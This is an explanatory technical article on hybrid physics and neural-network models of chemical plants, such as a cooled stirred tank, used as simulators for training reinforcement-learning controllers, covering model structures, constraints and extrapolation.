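# Hybrid physics and neural-network plant models as training environments for reinforcement learning

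## What is a hybrid plant model, and why would a controller be trained in one?

A hybrid plant model, or grey-box model, is a mathematical model of an industrial process that combines equations from physics and chemistry with a component, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to measurements. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when chemical engineers wanted usable predictions from scarce data. These models can also be used to train controllers by reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller then applies what it learned to the real process, including behavior that worked only because the model was wrong, so the choice of model affects safety as well as accuracy.

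### Plants, inputs and limits

In process control, the plant is the physical process that someone wants to control, such as a chemical reactor, a sewage treatment works or the heating system of a building. Its state is the quantities that describe its condition at a given moment, such as temperatures, concentrations and liquid levels. Control inputs are the quantities that an operator or an automatic controller can set, often by moving a valve. Disturbances, such as the weather and the quality of the raw material, also affect the plant, but nobody can set them. *Process dynamics* (Skogestad, 2009) describes the controller's job as adjusting the inputs to keep a chosen quantity close to its target, the set point, despite the disturbances.

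A standard small example is the cooled stirred tank. Liquid containing a substance A flows in continuously, a stirrer mixes it, A turns into a product B and gives off heat, and the mixture flows out at the same rate. Coolant in a jacket around the tank carries heat away. The state is the concentrations of A and B and the temperature of the mixture. The control input is the jacket temperature, and the disturbances are the flow rate, concentration and temperature of the feed. Industrial reactors that make polymers for plastic bottles behave similarly but have more complicated chemistry, according to *Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor* (1999), a teaching module from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

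Every plant also has operating limits. The tank has a maximum safe temperature, which matters because heat speeds up the reaction and a faster reaction releases more heat. Breaking such limits can damage equipment, spoil the product or injure people (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024, *PC-Gym*).

Real plants are much larger than one tank. An oil refinery or a pulp mill typically has 1,000 to 5,000 measured variables, according to lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara. Instruments read temperatures and flows every few seconds or minutes, but a laboratory may measure product quality only once per eight-hour shift, or once a week. A plant can therefore have years of records but few measurements of product quality, which its owner cares about most. The records also contain little data on what happens far from the plant's set points, because a well-run plant spends most of its time near them.

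### Trial and error, and where to do it

Reinforcement learning describes control as a repeated exchange. At each time step the controller observes the state and picks an action, which here means a value for the control input. The plant moves to a new state, and a formula chosen by the designer turns the result into a number, the reward. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over time:

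G = R_1 + γ R_2 + γ² R_3 + …

R_1, R_2 and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Because the policy maximises the whole sum, it can select an action with a low immediate reward if that action leads to higher rewards later.

PC-Gym, an open-source collection of simulated chemical processes, includes the cooled tank. In its version, the policy chooses a coolant temperature between 295 and 302 kelvin every 25 seconds of simulated time. The reward is the negative squared difference between the concentration of A and its set point, so a perfect step scores zero. Bloor and colleagues trained three common algorithms for 50,000 steps each. All three learned to follow changes in the set point, although one settled slightly off target at two of the three set points.

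On a real tank, those 50,000 steps would take about two weeks of nonstop operation, even though the process has only one input. The policy would begin with more or less random actions. The simulation also restarts after every 25 minutes of simulated time, about 830 times in all, and a real reactor can't be returned to its starting condition instantly. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, conclude that learning from scratch on an industrial plant would need prohibitive amounts of data. They train the policy first in a model and continue on the plant once it is roughly competent. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, add that an untrained policy keeps encountering unfamiliar situations and may respond by driving the plant into an unexpected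 state. A simulator also lets engineers vary the air temperature or the feed composition at random during training, which no operator would do to a plant in production.

The model in which the policy learns is its training environment. It never matches the plant exactly, and engineers call the difference plant-model mismatch. Later training on the plant can correct for some of this mismatch, but the policy that takes the first actions there has been trained only in the model. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a bioprocess example in which a policy was first trained at length in an approximate model and then adapted to the true process. The policy outperformed a conventional model-based controller because it handled uncertainty and the model's inaccuracies better.

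A plant model can also be used for model predictive control, the established advanced method, which solves a new optimisation problem at every time step, looking a fixed number of steps ahead. Kubosawa and colleagues treat it and reinforcement learning as different routes to much the same optimum. Reinforcement learning does the heavy computation beforehand and need not stop at a fixed horizon, which suits strongly nonlinear processes, but training is not guaranteed to succeed. In PC-Gym, a predictive controller beat all three learned policies, but it had a perfect model of the tank, which no real plant has.

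### Three kinds of model

A first-principles model, also called mechanistic or white-box, consists of equations that express known laws, such as conservation of mass and energy and the physics of heat transfer. Writing one takes a lot of time from people who understand the process in depth. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that such models may remain valid beyond the conditions in which engineers calibrated them. The models fail where a mechanism has no good equation, or where a parameter treated as constant drifts with age or operating conditions. They also usually need data, because the laws fix the form of the equations but engineers normally take some of the constants from experiments.

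A data-driven surrogate, or black-box model, contains no physical equations. Engineers fit a flexible function, such as a neural network, to records of the plant's inputs and outputs. This is quick and requires little knowledge of the process, but it takes more data than a physical model, and the predictions may not hold far outside the recorded conditions. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024) write in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They put the cost of a single run of a mammalian cell culture in a quarter-litre vessel at several hundred dollars, so filling the gaps with more experiments is often too expensive.

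A hybrid model keeps the physical equations that engineers trust and learns the rest from data. Calibrating a first-principles model fits only a few constants, while a hybrid model learns a whole relationship whose form nobody specified in advance. The learned part may sit inside the physical equations or correct their output. Schweidtmann and colleagues show how this can reduce the number of experiments, using a process with three adjustable factors. If each factor must be tested at a high and a low value, in all combinations, a black-box model needs eight experiments. If the effect of one factor is known up to a constant, four are enough, and the hybrid model can make predictions for untested values of that factor.

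The weakness of a hybrid is that its physical equations can be wrong. An error in them biases the whole model, and training the network on more data may not correct it. Lawrence and colleagues warn that when the equations have the wrong structure, a network that feeds into them should not be expected to do better than the equations alone.

### From bioreactors to training environments

Later authors usually cite *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling* (Psichogios and Ungar, 1992) as the start of hybrid modeling. Psichogios and Ungar modeled a fed-batch bioreactor, a vessel in which microorganisms grow while an operator gradually adds nutrients. A partial first-principles model described the known parts of the process, and a neural network estimated the parameters that instruments could not measure and were hard to derive from theory. The hybrid predicted much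 more accurately than ordinary black-box networks, both within and beyond the range of its training data, and it needed far fewer training examples.

Psichogios and Ungar also compared the network with two standard ways of estimating unmeasured parameters. The network gave better estimates when no prior model of the parameters existed. It also supplied a model of the parameters, not only estimates of their values, so the hybrid could predict future behaviour and engineers could use it to optimise the process. A training environment needs this predictive ability because it must produce the next state for actions that nobody has yet taken.

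Thompson and Kramer (1994), in *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, arranged the parts differently for a penicillin fermentation. They started from a simple model of the process, used a network to compensate for its inaccuracy, and constrained the result with mass and component balances. Where training data were missing, the simple model determined the prediction. They too reported that the hybrid needed less data and extrapolated more reliably to conditions outside those the data covered.

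The approach then spread under several names. Oussar and Dreyfus (2001), in *How to Be a Gray Box*, called it semi-physical modelling. Von Stosch, Oliveira and colleagues (2014), in *Hybrid semi-parametric modeling in process systems engineering*, called it hybrid semi-parametric modelling, which Schweidtmann and colleagues shorten to hybrid modelling. The motive has hardly changed. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026), which cites the 1992 paper, concerns polymer reactions whose rates are only partly known.

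Reinforcement learning came to the process industries largely independently of hybrid modelling. In 2020, Pan and colleagues listed two kinds of model in which a policy might train, data-driven and first-principles. In January 2024, a survey by Lawrence and colleagues still treated reinforcement learning and hybrid modelling with mathematical optimisation as two distinct approaches to control. There is little technical obstacle to combining them, because a learning algorithm needs only the next state and the reward from its environment, and a hybrid model can supply the next state as readily as any other simulator.

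### The tank in equations

The tank's equations all follow from one bookkeeping rule, which Skogestad calls the balance principle: the change in the amount of something equals what flows in, minus what flows out, plus what the process generates, minus what it consumes. Applied to A, to B and to energy, the rule gives

V dC_A/dt = F (C_Af − C_A) − V r

V dC_B/dt = −F C_B + V r

ρ c_p V dT/dt = ρ c_p F (T_f − T) + (−ΔH) V r + UA (T_c − T)

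with these symbols:

- V is the volume of liquid in the tank, which stays constant, and t is time.
- C_A and C_B are the concentrations of A and B in the tank; C_Af is the concentration of A in the feed, which contains no B.
- F is the volume of liquid that flows in, and out, per unit of time.
- r is the reaction rate: the amount of A that turns into B per unit of volume and time.
- T, T_f and T_c are the temperatures of the tank, the feed and the jacket.
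- ρ and c_p are the density and heat capacity of the liquid, which together give the heat needed to warm a given volume by one degree.
- ΔH is the heat of reaction, negative for a reaction that releases heat, so that −ΔH is positive.
- UA is the heat that crosses the tank wall per unit of time for each degree of difference between tank and jacket.

On the right side of the energy balance, the first term is the effect of the cold feed, the second is the heat of the reaction, and the third is the heat exchanged with the jacket. The equations assume perfect mixing, so the outflow has the same composition and temperature as the tank's contents.

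Skogestad works through an example of this type of tank with a volume of 0.9 cubic metres. The feed enters at 0.1 cubic metres a minute and 300 kelvin, with 10 kilomoles of A per cubic metre, and the jacket is at 430 kelvin. The reaction is reversible, so r is the net rate. The tank reaches a steady state at 444 kelvin, with 2.27 kilomoles of A per cubic metre left. The left-hand sides of the balances are then zero, so the first balance gives r = 0.1 × (10 − 2.27) / 0.9, or about 0.86 kilomoles per cubic metre per minute. The reaction releases about 62 megajoules a minute. Warming the feed absorbs about 58 megajoules of this, and the jacket removes the other 4.

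Because of those proportions, 20 percent more feed cools the tank by just two degrees, but with 50 percent more, the cold liquid puts the reaction out and the temperature falls to 349 kelvin. Records from steady running near 444 kelvin would not include this drop.

Engineers can write down the three balances with confidence for almost any liquid in such a tank. The rate r is harder to write down because it depends on the chemistry, and often on catalysts and impurities that nobody has fully characterised. PC-Gym uses the textbook form r = k C_A exp(−E / (R_g T)), where k and E are constants of the reaction and R_g is the gas constant. The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to temperature. With Skogestad's constants, warming from 444 to 454 kelvin speeds up the forward reaction by about 43 percent. A real reaction may follow a different formula, so the natural hybrid keeps the balances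 and uses a neural network to compute r.

That network has three inputs, C_A, C_B and T. A data-driven surrogate of the same tank must learn the effects of those three and four more: the feed's flow, concentration and temperature, and the jacket temperature. With one high and one low value for each input, as before, the hybrid's network has 8 combinations to cover and the surrogate has 128. Both counts are too low because the rate curves so sharply with temperature, but the hybrid's network still has far fewer combinations to cover. The hybrid's equations also give the effect of a change in feed flow on the balances, even for a flow the plant has never had.

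The balances place no such check on r itself. If the tank moves to a temperature missing from the records, the network's estimate of r may be wrong, and any error enters all three equations. Training makes such moves likely, because a policy tries unusual actions and keeps those that score well, including any that score well only because the model is wrong there. A hybrid training environment should therefore be judged on whether the physics improves predictions outside the data and whether it leaves fewer errors for a policy to exploit. A model may be more accurate on average in unfamiliar conditions and still be a poor training environment, because a policy can exploit even a single error that raises its reward.

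## How are physical laws and neural networks joined in one model?

An engineer building a hybrid model has to decide which physical knowledge to include and where to connect the network. Schweidtmann and colleagues distinguish two types of knowledge. Structuring knowledge is about which variables interact. In the stirred tank, one reaction uses up A, produces B and releases heat, so the same rate r appears in all three balances. Forming knowledge is about the mathematical form of a relationship, such as r being proportional to C_A. A network that computes r from C_A, C_B and T uses only structuring knowledge.

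An error in either type biases the model, so Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend starting with only the equations the engineer is certain of, then adding others and checking each time whether the predictions improve.

They also use the word "hybrid" more narrowly than many authors. Their definition requires one part built from knowledge, whose parameters have a physical meaning, and another built from data, whose parameters do not. By this definition, a first-principles model completed with an empirical formula is a grey-box model but not a hybrid, and so is a neural network whose layers follow the layout of the process. They treat physics-informed neural networks, whose training penalises violations of known equations, as a separate method. Such a network mainly replaces an existing physical model that is rigorous but slow, while a hybrid uses data to fill the gaps in an incomplete one.

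### The serial hybrid

In a serial hybrid, the output of one part of the model is an input to the other. Usually the network computes a quantity that the physical equations need. In *Hybrid modelling of a sugar boiling process* (2012), for example, a network estimates how fast sugar crystals grow, and a mass balance uses the result.

For the tank, suppose chemists are sure that the rate is proportional to the concentration of A but do not know how it depends on temperature. The rate is then

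r = k_NN(T) C_A

where k_NN is a network with a single input, the temperature. Putting this into the balances gives

dC_A/dt = (F/V)(C_Af − C_A) − k_NN(T) C_A

dC_B/dt = −(F/V) C_B + k_NN(T) C_A

dT/dt = (F/V)(T_f − T) + (−ΔH/(ρ c_p)) k_NN(T) C_A + (UA/(ρ c_p V))(T_c − T)

Some properties now hold whatever the network's weights are. All the A that the reaction uses up becomes B. If the last operation in the network is an exponential, k_NN is always positive and the reaction can't run backwards. The reaction also stops when A runs out, so an exact solution of the equations never has a negative concentration of A. However, the value of k_NN at a given temperature can still be wrong.

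The factor C_A is forming knowledge, and it can be wrong. In the tank that *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses as a test problem, B also turns back into A, so the net rate is k_A C_A − k_B C_B. If an operator shuts off the feed to such a tank, the reaction settles at a mixture of A and B. The hybrid above would predict that the reaction continues until no A is left, and more training data could not correct this. The calculations below use the operating point of Skogestad's tank, whose reaction is also reversible, but treat the reaction as irreversible.

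### Training when nobody can measure the rate

No instrument measures r. The obvious solution is to rearrange the first balance,

r = (F/V)(C_Af − C_A) − dC_A/dt

then estimate the slope dC_A/dt from successive readings and fit the network to the resulting values of r. Measurement noise makes this unreliable. At Skogestad's operating point r is 0.86 kilomoles per cubic metre per minute. If each reading of C_A can be off by 0.05, a slope calculated from readings one minute apart can be off by 0.1, or 12 percent of r. With readings five seconds apart, the error can reach 1.2, which is more than r itself.

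The usual method therefore compares only quantities that instruments can measure:

1. Start from a measured state and integrate the balances numerically, with the recorded feed and jacket conditions and the network's current weights.
2. Compare the predicted concentrations and temperatures with the measurements, using a loss such as L = Σ_i [ (C_A(t_i) − C_A,i)²/s_C² + (T(t_i) − T_i)²/s_T² ]. Here C_A,i and T_i are the measurements at time t_i, and s_C and s_T are typical measurement errors, which put the two quantities on a common scale.
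3. Calculate how a small change in each weight would change L, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Repeat until L stops falling.

The third step is the difficult one. A change in a weight w alters the reaction rate, which alters the temperature, which alters the rate again. Differentiating the balance for A with respect to w gives an equation that follows this chain of effects:

dS_C/dt = −(F/V + k_NN) S_C − C_A (∂k_NN/∂w + (dk_NN/dT) S_T)

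S_C and S_T are the sensitivities of the predicted C_A and T to the weight, and S_T has a similar equation of its own. The solver can integrate both equations together with the balances, but this adds two equations for every weight, which is slow for a large network. Current software usually applies the chain rule backwards through the solver instead, which gives the gradient for all the weights in one backward pass.

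At Skogestad's steady state, C_A is 2.27, r is 0.86 and the true k is 0.38 per minute. Suppose the network's value, k_NN, is 10 percent too low. In the first simulated minute, the reaction then consumes 0.086 kilomoles per cubic metre too little, so the predicted C_A rises to about 2.36 while the measured one stays at 2.27. The reaction also releases about 6 megajoules too little heat. Warming the tank's contents by one degree takes about 3.6 megajoules, so the predicted temperature drops by 1.7 degrees. A higher k_NN at 444 kelvin would reduce both errors, so the gradient step raises it.

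Because temperature readings are far more frequent than laboratory analyses, most of the information about the rate may come from the temperature. Any error in the heat of reaction used in the equations then causes an error in the estimated rate. If the engineer's figure for ΔH is 10 percent too large, the model reproduces the steady temperature with a rate of 0.78 instead of 0.86. The balance for A then gives a concentration of 2.97 and a k of 0.26, which is about 30 percent too low. The model still fits the temperature perfectly, so only a measurement of A would reveal the error.

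*Efficient hybrid modeling and sorption model discovery for non-linear advection-diffusion-sorption systems* (2023) models columns in which a solid takes up a dissolved substance, using a neural network to supply the rate of uptake. The data came from simulations, so the network's rate could be compared with the true one. For one of the rate laws, the hybrid reproduced the concentrations well but underestimated the uptake. Lawrence and colleagues likewise warn that serial hybrids are harder to design when the network's output cannot be observed.

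Schweidtmann and colleagues describe a two-step alternative from 2021. The first step estimates a separate value of k for each time interval, penalizing abrupt changes, and the second fits a network to the resulting pairs of T and k. Each step is easier than training through the solver. However, the method needs measurements of every time-varying output, and it may understate how strongly the process reacts to its own state.

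*Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* is a recent example of training through the solver. The network predicts only the concentration of radicals, the reactive chain ends that consume the raw material, and a mass balance supplies the rest of the model. In a test on new recipes with noisy data, the typical error in the fraction converted was 0.013, compared with 0.31 for a network that learned the entire differential equation and 0.68 for one that predicted each time step from the last. The test data came from a simulator with much the same mass balance as the hybrid, so the built-in structure was bound to be nearly correct, which might not be true for a real reactor.

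### The parallel hybrid

A parallel hybrid starts from a complete physical model and adds a learned correction to its output:

x(t+1) = f_phys(x(t), u(t)) + g_NN(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the state, u contains the control inputs and disturbances, f_phys is the physical model's prediction for the next time step, and g_NN is the network. Schweidtmann and colleagues reserve the term for models whose physical part could describe the plant on its own, so the network only improves the prediction. For the tank, f_phys could be the three balances with a textbook rate formula and constants from the literature.

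Training can be simple if the records contain the full state. The engineer runs the physical model for one step from each recorded state, subtracts its prediction from the next measurement, and fits the network to the differences, so no gradient has to pass through the solver. *A Hybrid Science-Guided Machine Learning Approach for Modeling Chemical Processes* (Sharma and Liu, 2021) describes such a model of a batch polymer reactor. The physical part left out the gel effect, a change in the reaction that becomes important once much of the raw material has reacted. Three networks learned the resulting errors in the conversion and in two measures of molecular weight.

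According to Lawrence and colleagues, the correction can also compensate for errors of unknown cause, which makes a parallel hybrid easier to maintain than a detailed physical model. But a parallel hybrid needs a usable physical model from the start. *Introducing Hybrid Modeling with Time-series-Transformers* (2023) compares the two structures for dextrose crystallisation. Its parallel version needs approximate growth kinetics, which may have to come from a related substance.

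A parallel hybrid, which adds the network's correction to the physical model's output, may not conserve mass even if its physical part does so exactly. If the network adds 0.1 to the predicted concentration of A and nothing to that of B, the model has created material. This can be avoided by correcting the reaction rate inside the equations instead, with r = r_textbook + δ_NN, where δ_NN is the learned correction. The mass balances then use the same corrected rate for every species, so the correction cannot create material.

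Far from the training data, the physical part of a parallel hybrid's sum remains usable, but the network's correction can take any value. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore expect parallel hybrids to extrapolate poorly in general. An ordinary network's correction does not fade to zero away from the data by itself, but the hybrid is safer there if the designer makes it do so, leaving only the physical model's prediction.

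### Physics as a penalty

In a physics-informed neural network, the equations appear only in the training loss. The basic version takes time as its input and returns the state at that time. With only the balance for A, the loss for the tank would be

L = Σ_i (Ĉ_A(t_i) − C_A,i)² + λ Σ_j [ dĈ_A/dt − (F/V)(C_Af − Ĉ_A) + r ]²

The hat marks the network's prediction. The first sum runs over the measurements and the second over collocation points, the times t_j at which the equation is evaluated during training. The expression in square brackets, the residual, is zero wherever the prediction satisfies the balance, and λ sets the weight given to violations. The residual contains r, so the method needs a formula for the reaction rate.

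The penalty is a soft constraint, meaning that training discourages violations of the equation but the finished network can still produce them. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, favours the physics over fit to the data but still does not make the equation hold exactly (*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, 2025).

Even a penalty close to zero may not show that the network obeys the physical law, because training evaluates the penalty only at the collocation points. *On the convergence of PINNs* (2023) proves that the training loss can approach zero while the loss over the whole domain is infinite. For example, an object at rest satisfies the equation for motion with friction, so a staircase-shaped curve can pass through every measurement, lie flat at every collocation point and jump in between. Its training loss is almost zero, but the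 motion it describes is impossible. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) lists the equations for heat, waves and fluid flow among those with the same problem. Steeper jumps require larger network weights, so a penalty on large weights discourages such solutions.

In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) trained a network on the wave equation with 144 collocation points. The residual had sharp minima exactly at those points, and the solution was wrong. Earlier work had succeeded with 10,201 points, which are much harder for a network to fit one by one. When Andersen and Matsubara added a penalty on how steeply the residual changes around each point, 144 points were enough.

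That remedy works between the collocation points, but a policy can also drive the model to temperatures or feed rates outside their range, where training never checked the equation. Small violations can then build up over a rollout, a risk that *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes as long-horizon drift. If a model of a closed vessel creates 0.1 percent extra material at each step, it has about 6 percent too much after 60 steps.

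### Hard constraints

*Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns* (2024) defines a hard constraint as one that the model's predictions cannot possibly violate. The balances in the serial tank model are hard constraints in this sense. A network that predicts the state directly can have them too, if a fixed final layer moves each prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the law. For linear laws of the form Ax + By = b, where x now stands for the network's inputs and y for its outputs, Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, use the exact formula

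y = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Ax + Bŷ − b)

where ŷ is the uncorrected prediction. In the tank's steady state, C_A and C_B must add up to the feed concentration of 10. If a network predicts 3.0 and 7.4, the sum is 0.4 too high, and the layer subtracts 0.2 from each. The result, 2.8 and 7.2, obeys the law, but the true values are 2.27 and 7.73. The correction has removed the inconsistency and left most of the error.

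Chen and colleagues compared the approaches on a simulated stirred tank that makes ethylbenzene. With each variable scaled to a maximum of 1, the plain network violated the balances by about 0.1, the network with a penalty by about 0.0001, and the one with the final layer by about 0.0000001, which is close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. In a simulation of a whole chemical plant, the penalty hardly reduced the violation and quadrupled the prediction error. The final layer cut the error by about a quarter when it was present during training, but made almost no difference to accuracy when added to a finished network.

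The same idea works for changes over time. *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* (2026) studies a closed, jacketed reactor in which each unit of A turns into two units of B, and B turns into C. Because 2c_A + c_B + c_C never changes in this reactor, the model has to keep that sum constant from one time step to the next.

Most laws in a reactor are nonlinear, because rates multiply concentrations and depend exponentially on temperature, so the exact formula no longer applies. In *PL-KKT-hPINN*, Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026) divide the operating range into regions and use a linear approximation of the law in each. The prediction then satisfies the approximation exactly but the law itself only roughly. On a simulated tank, they compared this method with a penalty, trying 30 sets of penalty weights. Even the smallest violation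 among these was orders of magnitude larger than with their own method.

One of the two equations in that test, the "total mass balance", is physically wrong. The reaction combines one molecule of A and two of B into one of C, so the sum of the three molar concentrations should be lower in the outflow than in the feed, but the equation requires it to be the same. The correct balances would preserve C_A + C_C and C_B + 2C_C. Mohammadi and colleagues generated their data with the same equation, so their tests could not reveal the mistake. On a real plant, a network with this hard constraint could not fit correct measurements, however much data it had. A soft constraint would let the network violate the equation somewhat to fit the data better.

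### Constraints on the direction of an effect

Engineers often know the direction of an effect but not its size. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) expresses such knowledge as a condition on derivatives. More heating power P at time step j must raise the predicted room temperature T at every later step k:

∂T_k/∂P_j > 0 for all j < k

The model meets the condition by calculating the effects of heating and heat loss in a separate part, so the network can learn the remaining behaviour freely. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) extends the method to buildings with several zones and suggests similar conditions for other fields.

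Another way is to restrict the signs of the weights. In the tank, the reaction should speed up with temperature, and a small network that guarantees this is

k_NN(T) = exp( d + Σ_j a_j tanh(b_j T + c_j) )

The slope of the exponent is Σ_j a_j b_j (1 − tanh²(b_j T + c_j)). Each term is positive if a_j and b_j are positive, so k_NN rises with temperature at all temperatures, including those missing from the records. *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (2024) also uses strictly positive weights in its model of a building. It avoids ReLU, a common activation function that returns zero for negative inputs and would erase the effect of cooling.

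The guarantee covers only the direction of the effect, not its size. It also harms the model where the assumed direction is wrong, as with enzyme-dependent reactions, which slow down once heat destroys the enzyme. In the tank, the condition should apply to k_NN and not to the tank's temperature over time. Extra cooling lowers the temperature at first, but it also lets unreacted A accumulate, and when that A reacts, the tank can become hotter than it would have been otherwise. A model forced to predict that more cooling always means a lower temperature later could not reproduce this behaviour.

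### Equations that must hold at every step

Some plant models also contain algebraic equations, which have no time derivative and must hold at every moment. Together with the balances they form a system of differential-algebraic equations. Lueg, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *A Simultaneous Approach for Training Neural Differential-Algebraic Systems of Equations*, study hybrids of the form

dx/dt = f(x, y, z)

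0 = h(x, y, z)

z = f_NN(x, w)

Here x contains the quantities that have balance equations, y contains those that the algebraic equations determine, and z contains the unknown terms, which a neural network with weights w computes.

One of their examples has four connected tanks, two of which always have the same liquid level. The condition x_0 = x_1 does not mention the flows that keep the levels equal, so a solver can't calculate those flows from it directly. It first has to differentiate the condition. Equal levels must change at equal rates, which gives

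(y_1 − y_3)/0.1 = y_2/0.5

where the y's are flows and 0.1 and 0.5 are the cross-sections of the two tanks. A second differentiation would give differential equations for the flows. The number of differentiations this takes, here two, is the index of the system, and a higher index makes both solving and training harder.

One group of methods runs the solver and then corrects it. *Semi-Explicit Neural DAEs* (2025) moves the state back onto the algebraic constraints during the solution. *Projected Neural Differential Equations for Learning Constrained Dynamics* (2024) instead corrects the rates of change so that the state moves along the constraint. *DAE-HardNet* (2025) enforces the equations to nearly machine precision, but it does so for corrected derivatives, and training only brings the network's own derivatives closer to the corrected ones.

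Lueg and colleagues instead train the model by dividing time into short intervals and describing each state by a polynomial on every interval. One optimisation then finds the network's weights and all the states together, with the physical equations as constraints. The solution satisfies the equations at selected points in each interval, but not necessarily between them. The method found accurate models for small problems, but it is slow. With exact second derivatives, training the four-tank model on three trajectories took 711 seconds on average. Approximating the derivatives cut this to 32 seconds, but one of the three attempts failed. For larger problems, they optimise each trajectory separately and update the weights with ordinary gradient steps.

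Their approach can also enforce inequalities, such as the rule that a concentration is never negative. They tested this on a simulated fed-batch bioreactor. The concentration S of the nutrient, or substrate, follows

dS/dt = (F/V)(S_f − S) − μ X/Y

where S_f is the concentration in the feed, X the concentration of cells, Y the mass of cells that grows from a unit of substrate, and μ the growth rate. In the true system, μ falls to zero as the substrate runs out. In the hybrid, a network computed μ from the state. Lueg and colleagues trained it on only two trajectories, which it fitted well, and then calculated what would happen from two new starting points.

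Lueg and colleagues did this calculation with a standard Runge-Kutta integrator and with an optimisation that included explicit lower bounds on the states. The results agreed from one starting point, but from the other the integrator produced a negative substrate concentration, while the bounded solution stayed at or above zero and was closer to the truth. The optimisation adds a correction to the network's growth rate and keeps the total correction as small as possible. The correction therefore overrides the network's output where the cells would otherwise consume substrate that isn't there. They add that a modified integrator could do much the same for a system this simple.

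Another remedy would be to build the dependence on substrate into the model's equations. The network would compute μ/S, the specific growth rate divided by the substrate concentration, and the model would multiply the result by S. Growth would then stop when the substrate ran out, just as the factor C_A stops the reaction in the tank when reactant A runs out.

The bounded method would need changes before it could serve as a training environment. It solves for a whole trajectory at once, so a correction at one moment can depend on what happens later. A policy chooses each action from the latest state, so the environment would have to solve a separate bounded problem at each of the tens of thousands of steps in a training run.

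## When do hybrid models predict correctly outside their training data?

While a policy is learning, it tries flows, temperatures and combinations of them that the plant's records do not contain, so a training environment has to predict beyond its data. Most published accuracy figures come from an easier test, in which the modeller holds out a random part of the data, trains the model on the rest, and compares its predictions with the held-out part. Because the held-out data come from the same conditions as the training data, a model can do well on this test and still fail at extrapolation, which is prediction for other conditions.

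Records can also lack some combinations of values, even when each value is within its recorded range. Samadi, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), in *A training strategy for hybrid models to break the curse of dimensionality*, use the convex hull of the training data as the boundary. This is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point, and they consider ordinary machine learning reliable only inside it. Suppose a tank's records contain high feed flows only at low temperatures, and low flows only at high temperatures. A high flow at a high temperature is then outside the hull, although the records contain each value separately.

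### Fewer inputs to learn

The argument for hybrids starts from the number of inputs. In the earlier example from Schweidtmann and colleagues, knowing the form of one factor's effect cut the experiments from eight to four. With factors x_1, x_2 and x_3, a black-box model of the output has the form

y = f(x_1, x_2, x_3)

and a hybrid has the form

y = x_3/(x_3 + p) · f(x_1, x_2)

if the designer knows that the effect of x_3 levels off in this particular way, with p a constant. The unknown function now has two inputs, and four results determine its four coefficients: a base value, one effect for each factor, and their interaction. If p is unknown too, the engineer needs at least one more experiment, with a different x_3.

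The hybrid model can predict correctly for values of x_3 outside the training data until a different physical mechanism becomes dominant, but for x_1 and x_2 it is still limited to the range of the training data.

The equation can also come before the network. If a known formula g(x_1, x_2) combines two factors and the network receives only the result, the model can handle new values of either factor as long as g stays within its training range. For example, at a fixed temperature and feed concentration, the fraction of A that reacts in a stirred tank depends on volume and flow only through V/F, the average time liquid spends in the tank. In Skogestad's tank, V/F is 9 minutes. A network trained on values around 9 can make predictions for a tank twice as large with twice the flow. Doubling the volume alone would raise V/F to 18 minutes, outside the training data.

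### The tank at 370 kelvin

Suppose a serial hybrid uses the rate r = k_NN(T) C_A, and the plant's records cover temperatures between 320 and 350 kelvin. The feed's flow, concentration and temperature and the jacket temperature appear only in the balances, so the model can handle new values of all four. A new feed concentration also changes C_A, which appears in the rate. The model can handle that change too if the rate is proportional to C_A, but otherwise its prediction would be biased.

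However, the network's input is the temperature of the mixture, which the model calculates from the other variables, including the feed flow. In Skogestad's tank, 50 percent more feed lowered the temperature by 95 degrees. The hybrid therefore predicts correctly for new flows and concentrations only while the resulting temperature stays between 320 and 350 kelvin.

Outside that range, nothing in the balances corrects k_NN. Suppose the true rate constant follows the textbook exponential, the Arrhenius equation k = k_0 exp(−E/(R_g T)), with E/R_g = 8,750 kelvin. Then

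k(370)/k(350) = exp[8750 × (1/350 − 1/370)] = exp(1.35) ≈ 3.9

What the network predicts at 370 kelvin depends on how its formula happens to continue beyond the data:

| Continuation of k_NN above 350 K | Predicted k(370)/k(350) |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0 |
| Straight line | 2.4 |
| Exponential of a straight line in T | 4.2 |
| Exponential of a straight line in 1/T | 3.9 |

All four continuations can agree up to 350 kelvin, so the records can't be used to distinguish them. The last one is correct only because it has more physics built in, namely the Arrhenius equation. The outputs of networks built from tanh functions eventually level off, including that of the network in the previous section whose k_NN always rises with temperature.

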